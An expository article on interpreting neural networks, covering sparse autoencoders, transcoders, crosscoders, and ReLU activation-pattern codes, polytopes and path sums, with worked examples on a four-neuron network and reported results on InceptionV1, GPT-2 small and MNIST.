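# Interpreting neural networks through activation patterns that span several layers

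## Neurons, feature directions and why one layer may not be enough

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain those computations in terms a person can follow, by identifying which parts of the network respond to what and how the output of one part feeds the next. With most of the field's tools, researchers find a pattern in the numbers at a single layer, say layer 12, and attach a meaning to it. A smaller family of methods describes patterns that span several layers. The reasons for using these methods come partly from the architecture of modern networks and partly from weaknesses in the single-layer tools.

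### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

The smallest computing part of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The classic choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is on when its total is above zero, and off otherwise. Without the nonlinear function, a hundred layers could compute only what one layer can, because a chain of linear steps is itself a linear step.

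Modern language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as a running sum. It starts out as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself. Every layer then takes the current vector as input ("reads" it) and adds its own output back in ("writes" to it). Attention layers move information between tokens: each of their parallel heads copies something from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the present one. The other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately and contains the neurons. Writing x for the stream at one token, a pair of layers does this:

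x′ = x + Attention(x and the streams of earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Before each layer reads the stream, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard size. Researchers who trace computations usually hold the scaling factor fixed for a given input, so that each layer's input is a linear function of the stream. After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

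Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Each layer also has a direct linear connection to every later layer, not just the next one. Elhage and colleagues call the strengths of these connections "virtual weights" and calculate them by multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights.

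### Features as directions

For each input, the neurons in a layer output a list of numbers called the activation vector. Early work on image models interpreted this vector one neuron at a time, with encouraging results. But researchers kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

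The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own, overlapping combination of neurons. A concept then corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space, the space of all its possible activation vectors. The limited size of the residual stream is another reason to expect overlap. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer model, the stream carries information from a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions to equally many neurons in the layers above.

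Overlapping directions should interfere with each other, but the ReLU limits the interference. Black and colleagues imagine a neuron A that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and a neuron B that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A "car" neuron in the next layer could have a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1.5. A car wheel activates both A and B at strength 1, so the total is 0.5 and the car neuron fires. A cat ear activates only A, so the total is −0.5 and the ReLU outputs zero. A picture with a cat ear and a dog nose would also make the car neuron fire, so this method works only if such combinations are rare.

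A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that either fires or doesn't, and four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. Training a language model minimizes a loss, the average surprise at the true next token. A neuron that fires for A alone gives a loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. A neuron that fires for both A and B gives a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

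A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for recovering feature directions. It is a small second network that rebuilds the activation vector x of one layer as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and each fᵢ(x) is a nonnegative number that gives the strength of feature i on this input. An encoder computes the strengths by applying a linear map and then a ReLU to x. Training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero. The penalty is essential because, with more directions than neurons, there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector as a sum, and sparsity singles one out. Bricken and colleagues trained such dictionaries, with 512 to 131,072 features, on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP layer of 512 neurons. They argue that the typical feature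 in the dictionary they studied most closely is interpretable. "Feature" here means one entry of the dictionary, which researchers hope corresponds to one concept.

An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain. It gives no account of how the MLP computed them, and that is a problem for anyone who wants to trace a circuit, the chain of features through which a model arrives at an answer. A typical SAE feature is a dense mixture of many neurons, so following an effect from a feature before an MLP to a feature after it means going through a very large number of neurons, each with its own ReLU. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, get around this with the per-layer transcoder (PLT). It has the same architecture as an SAE and differs in its training target. Where the SAE tries to reproduce its own input, the transcoder takes the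 input of an MLP layer and tries to predict that layer's output:

z = ReLU(Ex + b), with prediction Dz + c

Here x is the MLP's input, z is the list of feature strengths, E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, and b and c are biases. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the MLP's true output, plus the sparsity penalty on z. Each feature now has one vector for reading (its row of E) and another for writing (its column of D). The direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's strength times the dot product of its writing vector with the later one's reading vector. Only the strength depends on the text, because the weights fix the dot product. The dot product therefore describes the connection on all inputs, which tracing SAE features through an MLP cannot provide.

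Dunefsky and colleagues also checked whether changing the target makes features harder to interpret. They examined 50 random features of each kind from one layer of a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which kind each feature was, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. That difference is too small to separate the two kinds with samples of this size.

### The renewed case for neurons

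In 2026 several papers questioned whether any of these dictionaries are necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the famous polysemantic neurons. Neurons in current models can output large negative numbers as well as large positive ones, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of these poles have one main function, though Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations.

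Much of the disagreement depends on which activations researchers examine. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, while activations sampled from the neuron's whole range are noticeably harder. They also compared 13 public transcoders with the underlying MLPs. In late layers, over half of all transcoder activity comes from features whose reading and writing vectors closely match those of a single neuron. The remaining features vary more from one training run to the next, which makes them less likely to reflect the model, but they pick up fine-grained concepts that neurons miss. For 75.6% of a set of two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase, compared with close to 0% for the best neuron.

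A neuron can seem polysemantic when judged by what activates it, but not when judged by what it adds to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that is active on two unrelated prompts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John". They estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

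Even if individual neurons were easy to interpret, explanations built from them would still be long. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selectively used part of one model's MLPs, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed other models the same 2.9% increase in loss and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. The share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma 3 still needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

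This evidence makes neurons a more serious alternative to learned features than they seemed in 2023. It helps much less in deciding whether a unit of description should be confined to one layer, since a neuron belongs to a single layer just as an SAE feature does.

### Why look across layers

The most obvious reason one layer may not be enough is that a concept that enters the residual stream early tends to stay there, so an SAE at every layer will find it again. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this duplication with a hypothetical model. Features 1 and 2 are present from layer L onward. The MLPs in layers L+2 and L+3 combine them, perhaps as a logical "and", into feature 3, and all three persist to layer L+4. Per-layer SAEs would list features 1 and 2 at five layers each and feature 3 at three layers, for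 a total of 13 features. In a diagram of how these features affect one another, most of the arrows would show only that a feature at one layer causes the same feature at the next. An ideal dictionary over all five layers would have three features and a very simple diagram.

That ideal motivates crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders. Crosscoders are dictionaries whose features read from or write to several layers at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The example is invented, but Lindsey and colleagues did find a good deal of structure that repeats from layer to layer in an 18-layer model.

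However, the shorter diagram may not be more accurate. In the same experiments, a feature's direction often drifted substantially between layers, so the feature does not seem to be just passively carried forward. A three-feature diagram omits these changes, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that its causal story "likely differs from that of the underlying model". Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Both results could hold, since later layers could respond similarly to somewhat different directions.

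A second reason is that several layers may compute one feature together. Leave attention aside and consider two successive MLP layers:

output = x + MLP₁(x) + MLP₂(x + MLP₁(x))

If the first layer's output has little effect on the second layer's computation, their combined output is close to x + MLP₁(x) + MLP₂(x), which is what a single layer with both sets of neurons would produce. The two layers then work almost in parallel, and a network could spread one feature over neurons in both. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition, and they think it is quite natural in a model that has more layers than a given computation has steps. A dictionary trained on either layer alone would find only a fragment of such a feature. The evidence that this happens is suggestive at best. Many features build up gradually over several layers, but this would also happen if one layer produced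 a feature and the next amplified it.

The last reason is that later layers are nonlinear, so scaling an activation vector can change the network's answer even though the vector's direction stays the same. This conflicts with the view that direction carries the meaning and length only the intensity. When Black and colleagues scaled up a hidden layer's activations in InceptionV1 for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. For example, a later neuron with a weight of 1 on some quantity and a bias of −3 is off when the quantity is 2 and on when scaling doubles it to 4. Enough switches of this kind change the direction of the activation vector in later layers, which changes the classification.

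Black and colleagues accept the objection that a direction should not have to keep its meaning so far outside the range the network normally produces, but they reply that the features-as-directions view doesn't indicate where that range ends. In transformers, normalization cancels a uniform scaling of the residual stream before the next layer receives it, but strengthening one feature relative to the others can still switch later neurons on or off. An SAE cannot capture this effect, because its training doesn't use what later layers do with the vector. Activation-pattern codes record this information as strings of ones and zeros that show which neurons are on across several consecutive layers.

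Whether any of these multi-layer units is worth adopting depends on two questions. The first is whether the effect of two units together equals the sum of their separate effects, in which case a person can study them one at a time. This isn't true for the car neuron, because A and B each have no effect on it alone but make it fire together. The second is how multi-layer units compare with per-layer ones in brevity, in the computation needed for training, and in faithfulness to the steps the model actually takes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built their method in *Circuit Tracing* on cross-layer transcoders, but they acknowledge that per-layer transcoders or plain neurons can still produce useful insights, and that a model rebuilt from learned features may use different mechanisms from the original.

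## How the on-off pattern across layers determines the output

A ReLU neuron either passes its total on unchanged or outputs zero. Deleting the neurons that are off for a given input leaves only linear steps, which combine into a single affine map, meaning one matrix multiplication plus a constant. For ReLU networks this is exact, which is why a string of ones and zeros marking which neurons are on can describe the computation.

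### Layers as gated matrices

Let z = Wx + s be the totals of one layer, with W its weights and s its biases. For each neuron, ReLU(z) = g·z, where the gate g is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With the gates on the diagonal of a matrix G, the layer's output is G(Wx + s), and multiplying by G blanks the rows of the neurons that are off. A network with two hidden layers and a linear output layer is then

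y = W₃G₂(W₂G₁(W₁x + s₁) + s₂) + s₃

Multiplying this out gives y = Ax + t, with

A = W₃G₂W₂G₁W₁

t = W₃G₂W₂G₁s₁ + W₃G₂s₂ + s₃

A and t depend on the input only through the gates, so all inputs with the same on-off pattern share them. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) compute the map that A and t define by running the network once, noting which neurons are on, zeroing the rows of the others and multiplying the matrices. The pattern also gives one inequality per neuron, and an input must satisfy all of them for the map to apply.

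A network small enough to work by hand shows all of this. It has two inputs, four neurons and no biases:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

c = ReLU(b − 2a)

d = ReLU(a + b)

y = c + d

At the input (2, 1), a is 1, b is 3, c is 1 and d is 4, so all four gates are on and y is 5. With this pattern, c equals (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = −x₁ + 3x₂ and d equals 2x₁, so the network computes x₁ + 3x₂.

At (4, 1), a is 3 and b is 5. The total for c is 5 − 6 = −1, which turns c off. That leaves only d, so the map is 2x₁ and y is 8, whereas the old map would have given 7.

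### Codes and polytopes

An activation-pattern code records which neurons in layers L to L+K are on for a given input to layer L. It has one digit per neuron, 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Black and colleagues call it a spline code, for reasons that come from approximation theory. A code's polytope is the set of all inputs to layer L that produce that code. In the small network, with digits in the order a, b, c, d, the point (2, 1) has code 1111 and the point (4, 1) has code 1101.

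Four neurons allow 16 codes, but only five of them occur:

| Code (a, b, c, d) | Where it applies | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | x₂ between x₁/3 and x₁, with x₁ positive | x₁ + 3x₂ |
| 1101 | x₂ between −x₁ and x₁/3, with x₁ positive | 2x₁ |
| 0111 | x₂ above both x₁ and −x₁ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ |
| 1001 | x₂ below both x₁ and −x₁ | x₁ − x₂ |
| 0000 | x₁ below both x₂ and −x₂ | 0 |

The other 11 codes cannot occur. For example, c cannot be on while b is off, because b is c's only source of positive input.

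Each of the five regions is a wedge with straight sides. Regions are convex with flat sides in general, and *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives a short proof. A first-layer neuron is on for inputs on one side of a flat boundary, so its state is a linear inequality on the input. Once the first layer's gates are fixed, each second-layer total is also a linear function of the input, and its sign gives another linear inequality. The same step works for every later layer. A region is therefore the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, and such a set is always convex. A later neuron's boundary can still bend, but only where it meets an earlier neuron's boundary, because the linear function that defines it changes there.

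Hanin and Rolnick also distinguish these activation regions from linear regions, which are the largest connected areas on which the network computes one affine function. If every neuron in some layer is off, earlier neurons can switch on or off without changing the output, so several activation regions merge into one linear region. Different on-off patterns can therefore correspond to the same affine function.

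Black and colleagues point out that a code identifies both a region of layer L's activation space and a pathway through layers L to L+K, since it lists the neurons that let a signal through. The two correspond because an activation vector's position in that space determines which neurons are on. Scaling the vector can therefore change its code by moving it across a region boundary.

### Neighbouring polytopes and Hamming distance

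Two polytopes share a border where some neuron's total is exactly zero, and crossing the border switches that neuron on or off. The neuron's output is zero at the border from either side, so the totals of later neurons don't jump. All the other totals normally keep their signs, so the two codes differ in one digit. They differ in more when several neurons have totals of zero all along the same border. This almost never happens with random weights and biases, but it happens in the small network because that network has no biases. Neurons b, c and d all switch off together when the input crosses from 0111 to 0000.

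Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, compute the distance to the nearest border by dividing the absolute value of each neuron's total by the steepness of that total as a function of the input, then taking the smallest result. At (2, 1) the total for c is 1 and its slopes are −1 and 3, so its distance is 1/√10, or about 0.32. The distance for a is 0.71, and those for b and d are at least 2. So c is the gate most likely to flip if the input moves a little, even though a's total is also 1.

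The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of digits in which they differ. Black and colleagues expect that the larger this distance is, the more the two affine maps differ. They suggest measuring the difference between the maps by subtracting one matrix from the other and taking the overall size of the result. If they are right, a network can treat two inputs similarly by sending them to nearby polytopes.

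The algebra partly supports this. Flipping one gate adds or removes all the paths through one neuron, which changes A by a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row. The row contains the slopes of the neuron's total with respect to the input, and the column contains the neuron's effect on each output. For c, the row is (−1, 3) and the effect on y is 1, so turning c off changes the map from (1, 3) to (1, 3) − (−1, 3) = (2, 0).

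But the size of the change varies from neuron to neuron. Turning a off instead gives (2, 2), which is less than half as far from (1, 3), although the Hamming distance is 1 in both cases. Black and colleagues therefore claim the relationship only "in expectation" and only if no neuron has unusually large weights. Hamming distance also doesn't measure how far past a border an input lies. For an input just past the border, the maps on either side give almost the same output, however different their matrices are. Experiments on codes can test whether the measure is useful in trained networks.

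### The output as a sum over paths

A is a product of matrices, and multiplying matrices means adding up products along chains of entries. Each chain is a path from an input through one neuron per layer to the output. For a path that runs from input xᵢ through neurons j and k, the contribution is

xᵢ × (weight from i to j) × gⱼ × (weight from j to k) × gₖ × (weight from k to y)

A path with any gate off contributes nothing. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, derive the formula for any number of layers by replacing each ReLU with its total times its gate and multiplying everything out. The small network has two inputs, two neurons in the first layer and two in the second, so it has eight paths:

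| Path | Product of weights | Contribution at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ → a → c → y | −2 | −4 |
| x₂ → a → c → y | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ → b → c → y | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ → b → c → y | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ → a → d → y | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ → a → d → y | −1 | −1 |
| x₁ → b → d → y | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ → b → d → y | 1 | 1 |

The contributions add up to 5. The four paths through c sum to 1, which is c's output, and the four through d sum to 4. At (4, 1), c is off, so the first four rows contribute nothing. The other four contribute 4, −1, 4 and 1, which add up to 8.

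Biases act as extra starting points for paths. Verbockhaven (2026), in *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network*, treats each bias as an additional input whose value is always 1. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) starts the bias terms at the hidden neurons, which is equivalent. Suppose neuron a had a bias of 0.2. Two paths would then start at that bias. The path through c would contribute −0.4 and the path through d would contribute 0.2. All gates stay on at (2, 1), so y would fall from 5 to 4.8. A bias in a later layer starts a shorter path, which passes through fewer gates.

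*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of the formula that also covers networks with biases, max-pooling (which keeps only the largest of several values) and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Skip connections add shorter paths. A layer with a skip connection multiplies the signal by (I + VGW), where I is the identity matrix, W contains the weights into the neurons and V the weights out of them. Multiplying out several of these factors gives one path that bypasses every layer, others that pass through a single layer, and so on up to paths through all of them. The MLP layers of a transformer add to the residual stream in this way.

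Gonon and colleagues write the output as an inner product of two lists. One holds the product of the weights along each path and is the same for all inputs. The other holds the input value for each path, replaced by zero if a gate blocks the path. The path products have an advantage over neuron activations as a description, because the size of an activation is partly an arbitrary choice of units. For example, multiplying the weights into a by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 raises the activation of a at (2, 1) from 1 to 10, but the path products, each path's contribution and the function the network computes all stay the same.

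The main drawback is that the number of paths grows as the product of the layer widths. Three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons give a billion paths between each input and each output. Verbockhaven notes that researchers rarely use the full list because it is so long.

The products are also far from independent, because paths share weights. Verbockhaven proves that for a network with n parameters and h hidden neurons, the path products can vary in only n − h independent directions for almost all parameter values. The small network has ten weights and four hidden neurons, so its eight products have six degrees of freedom. For example, the product for x₁ → a → c times the product for x₂ → a → d must equal the product for x₂ → a → c times the product for x₁ → a → d. In the table, both results are 2.

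Grouping paths is one way to shorten the list. Lim and colleagues define the linear model of a set of connected neurons as the sum of the models of the single paths inside it. This sum counts only when every neuron in the set is on. Grouping is valid as long as the gates are fixed, because the terms add.

### When a gate flips, the parts interact

The path sum accounts for an output the network has already produced. People usually also want to know what would happen if a part were missing. Removing a neuron means setting its output to zero and recomputing everything after it. The neuron's effect is the network's output with it minus the network's output without it.

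In the small network at (2, 1), y is 5. Without a, both c and d receive only the 3 from b, and y rises to 6, so the effect of a is −1. Without b, the total for c is −2, so c turns off. Then d and y are both 1, so the effect of b is 4. Without either a or b, y is 0, so their joint effect is 5.

The interaction term is the joint effect of two units minus the sum of their separate effects. Here it is 5 − (−1 + 4) = 2. Studying a and b one at a time would account for only 3 of their joint effect of 5.

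The missing 2 comes from c. Removing b lowers c's total to −2, but the ReLU outputs 0 instead. We can confirm this by freezing the gates, so that c passes on its total even when it is negative. Removing b then gives y = −2 + 1 = −1, so the effect of b is 6. The effect of a is still −1, because removing a flips no gate. The two effects now sum to 5.

Freezing the gates restores additivity, but the frozen calculation gives the wrong output when b is missing. It predicts −1, while the real network gives 1 and could never give −1, since y is the sum of two ReLU outputs. Path contributions with frozen gates divide up the actual output correctly, but they do not predict the result of an intervention that flips a gate.

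The sign of an interaction also depends on where the comparison starts. If both neurons start absent, y starts at 0. Adding a alone brings y to 1, adding b alone brings it to 6, and adding both brings it to 5. The interaction is then 5 − (1 + 6) = −2. It is negative because a suppresses c, so a and b together produce less than the sum of what each produces alone. Either starting point is valid, but readers can't properly interpret an interaction value without knowing which one was used.

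Even with the gates frozen, the effects of removing individual neurons don't always add up, although the contributions of paths do. For example, neurons a and c lie one after the other. Removing them separately has effects of −1 and 1, but removing both has an effect of 2, even though no gates other than theirs change. The sum of the separate effects differs from the joint effect because it counts the two paths that run through both neurons twice, and those paths contribute −2 in total. In a plain stack of layers, neurons in the same layer, like a and b, never share a path, so this double counting doesn't occur.

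For a fixed pattern, the paths' contributions add exactly. If changing one part flips a gate, the other parts' contributions change too. The gate of c depends on all four paths that arrive at it, so no single path determines whether that gate is open. How much this matters in a large model depends on how often removing something flips gates and how much signal those gates carry. Measuring this requires testing additivity in such models.

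### How many patterns a network uses

A network with N neurons has 2ᴺ possible on-off patterns. In the worst case, each new neuron cuts every existing region in two, and mathematicians have built networks that come close to this kind of growth. Hanin and Rolnick describe a network in which 3n + 4 neurons produce a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth. The network is fragile, since adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases destroys most of the function's linear pieces.

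Ordinary networks fall far below that limit. Hanin and Rolnick proved that with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of neurons, whatever the depth. They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST images of handwritten digits and counted the regions exactly. The count along a line started very close to the number of neurons, fell slightly early in training and then rose again, but stayed near its starting value throughout.

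In two dimensions, Hanin and Rolnick's theory predicts about N²/2 regions. For a network of three layers with 32 neurons each, this is 4,608, compared with 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, possible codes. They tried to raise the number of regions by training such networks to memorize random labels for random points, a task on which more regions should help, but the number rose only by a small factor. They argue that a neuron creates many regions only if its total crosses zero many times as the input moves. This requires totals that are either very steep or finely coordinated, and training does not seem to produce either easily.

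The small counts are for lines and planes through the input space. For the full space of n dimensions, the estimate for N neurons is roughly Nⁿ/n!, and when the network has no more neurons than dimensions, the theorem's bound is 2ᴺ again. The 96-neuron network has far fewer neurons than an MNIST image has pixels (784), so the theorem does not lower the limit below 2⁹⁶ there. Listing every polytope is hopeless for any realistic network, so Black and colleagues work with groups of similar codes. Results from Sattelberg and colleagues suggest that groups may be enough, since they could cluster the regions of their networks and keep much of the accuracy.

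Inputs also lie close to the borders. In the MNIST experiments, the average distance from an input to the nearest border stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. If the same trend holds for much larger networks, almost any intervention in them will flip some gate. A single flip near a border changes the output very little, so the effect of an intervention depends on all the flips combined. Requiring two codes to match exactly would then be too strict a test of whether a network treats two inputs alike.

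### Max-affine splines and smooth activations

The name "spline code" comes from a theory in *Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) that connects neural networks with the mathematics of approximation. A spline is a function assembled from simple pieces, each valid in its own region. Defining one usually requires specifying both the pieces and the regions, but a max-affine spline takes the largest of several affine functions, so the pieces determine the regions. ReLU, the larger of 0 and z, is the simplest interesting case. A layer is a set of these splines side by side, and a network is a composition of layers.

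The composition is still affine on each region, but it is usually no longer a maximum of affine functions. Such a maximum is always convex, so its slope never decreases from left to right. In the small network, if x₂ stays at 1 while x₁ increases from −1, the slope of y is 2, then 1 once a turns on, then 2 again once c turns off. The drop from 2 to 1 comes from the negative weight between a and c. This is why the code needs a digit for every neuron in the run of layers and can't be replaced by choosing the largest piece.

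Many language models use smooth activation functions such as GELU, which have no sharp switch between on and off. *From Hard to Soft* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) extends the theory by treating the choice of region as uncertain. A ReLU outputs one of two pieces, 0 or z, while the soft version averages them, weighting each by the probability that the input belongs to its region. The result is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), known as the sigmoid gated linear unit. Adding an adjustable sharpness gives the swish function, which ranges from purely linear to ReLU. GELU also multiplies z by a gate, in this case the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The gate is about 0.16 at z = −1, 0.84 at z = 1 and almost exactly 1 at z = 3.

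The path sum still holds for any one input, with fractional gates in place of zeros and ones. But there is no longer a region in which the gates stay constant. Every change to the input shifts every gate a little, so neurons can interact without any of them switching on or off. The effect is small for neurons whose totals are far from zero and larger for those near zero.

With GELU, the gate also no longer equals the slope. When a ReLU neuron is on, both are 1, so the same matrix A reproduces the output and predicts its response to small changes. For GELU at z = 1, the gate is 0.84 but the slope is about 1.08. Freezing a GELU network therefore means choosing between a linear map that reproduces the output and one that predicts its response to small changes. Black and colleagues accept that such a network needs a code made of probabilities. Turning its activations into ones and zeros is an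 approximation because it discards how far each gate is open.

Attention is a bigger obstacle. Gonon and colleagues exclude it from their otherwise broad framework, and Black and colleagues leave open how polytopes should work when attention multiplies activations from different tokens. Holding the attention weights fixed for a given prompt makes each head a linear map, so the path expansion still works. But those weights depend on the activations, just as gates do, so a calculation that holds them fixed can be wrong whenever an intervention would have changed them.

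## What activation-pattern codes capture in trained networks

Every ReLU network has gates and polytopes, even one with random weights. The fact that the affine maps are exact is therefore not evidence that codes correspond to anything a person would recognize. That evidence has to come from trained networks, where researchers have looked at whether training improves the gates and whether inputs with similar codes have similar meanings.

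### How much of the learning is in the gates

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, found a way to separate the gates from the weights. They used pairs of networks with the same architecture. The "feature network" processes the input as usual, and the on-off states of its neurons become the gates of the "value network". Each neuron in the value network then outputs

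(its own total) × (the gate of the matching neuron in the feature network)

even if its own total is negative. This let them freeze the feature network and train the value network's weights from scratch. The gates still vary from one input to the next, but the rule that sets them no longer changes.

The frozen gates came either from a network with random weights or from an ordinary ReLU network that they had already trained. These are some of the test accuracies on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

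| Task and network | Random gates | Gates from a trained network | Ordinary ReLU training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 96.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 64.9% | 71.4% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with average pooling | 67.1% | 79.7% | 80.3% |

Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that almost all the useful information is in the gates. The last row fits this well, since learned gates close 12.6 of the 13.2 points between random gates and ordinary training. But the result depends on the setup. When they trained the network in the middle row with a different optimizer, accuracy was 58.9% with random gates, 63.1% with learned gates and 67.0% with ordinary training, so learned gates closed only about half the gap. Weights trained with random gates also do surprisingly well, given that guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10.

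The gates keep improving for most of training. Lakshminarayanan and Singh saved a network every ten passes through the data and trained new weights using the gates from each saved copy. Accuracy rose from 72% with the earliest gates to about 79% with the latest.

They also propose comparing two inputs with the neural path kernel, which is the dot product of the inputs times the number of paths from any one input unit that are open for both. In the small network of the previous section, the inputs (2, 1) and (4, 1) have codes 1111 and 1101. Both neurons in the first layer are on for both inputs, but only d is in the second layer, which leaves 2 × 1 = 2 shared paths. The dot product is 9, so the kernel is 18. Unlike Hamming distance, which adds up mismatches over all layers, the number of shared paths is a product over layers. A small overlap in one layer therefore makes two inputs dissimilar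 even if their codes match in every other layer.

The kernel has a theoretical justification. In a network with infinitely wide layers, if the gates are fixed and independent of the starting weights, a training step on one input initially changes the output for another in proportion to the kernel's value for that pair. So shared gates matter for how networks learn, but a person might still be unable to make sense of them.

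### Grouping inputs by their codes

Black and colleagues made the first sustained attempt to interpret large trained networks through codes, although they credit Srivastava and colleagues with clustering the codes of a small MNIST network in 2015. They studied InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They hypothesize that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar affine maps. If so, a direction with several meanings should pass through several regions that each have a single meaning.

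To find such regions, they used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby points. They first applied it to ordinary activation vectors. Sharkey, one of the paper's lead authors, later said that for GPT-2 small they took six tokens from each 1,024-token sequence and used all 3,072 neurons of an MLP layer. For InceptionV1, they used all the channels at one image position. Most of the clusters seemed to have a single meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state.

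Replacing GPT-2's activations with ones and zeros and clustering the resulting codes by Hamming distance again produced recognizable groups. In early layers, one cluster contained "http" and "https", and in later layers another contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. Some codes ran from a middle layer to the end of the model. Codes for the last four layers included a cluster of decimal points, and codes for the last five included a cluster of expressions for spans of time.

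Black and colleagues were mildly surprised that this worked, because a code leaves out how strongly each neuron fires. Their explanation is that the thousands of inequalities behind a code confine the vector to a small region, so the code retains much of the information about magnitude.

The evidence that clusters have single meanings consists of examples, with no count or blind rating. It was unclear whether the common element in one cluster was a following comma or a kind of pronoun.

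A further experiment weakened the case for codes. Black and colleagues extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT-2 small using nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates each activation vector as a sum of nonnegative multiples of a few fixed directions. If a strong version of their hypothesis were true, even these directions would cross many polytope boundaries and change meaning along the way. They checked which clusters of codes contained the activation vectors closest to each direction, and found that the directions mostly had a single meaning each, as did those in InceptionV1. They accept that some directions keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer. For these meanings, the code adds little to the direction itself.

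### Boundaries between classes

Black and colleagues' second prediction was that a network has more polytope boundaries between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class. Activation vectors for images of different classes are also further apart, and a longer line crosses more boundaries anyway. They therefore divided the Hamming distance between two codes by the ordinary distance between the two vectors to get a density of boundaries.

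In the trained InceptionV1, this density was lower within a class than between classes. A t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the spread of the data, gave t = −14.7 (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶). That rules out chance, but the difference was small, and the chart's vertical axis starts at 80% to make it visible. An untrained network did not have a lower density within classes, so the effect comes from training, not from the geometry of the measure.

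The difference was larger in layers closer to the output. Black and colleagues expected this, because two photographs of dogs can have quite different lines and curves but both contain fur and a dog's face. The last layers of a classifier should also separate its classes. The more informative result is that the codes differ by more than one would expect from the distance between the vectors.

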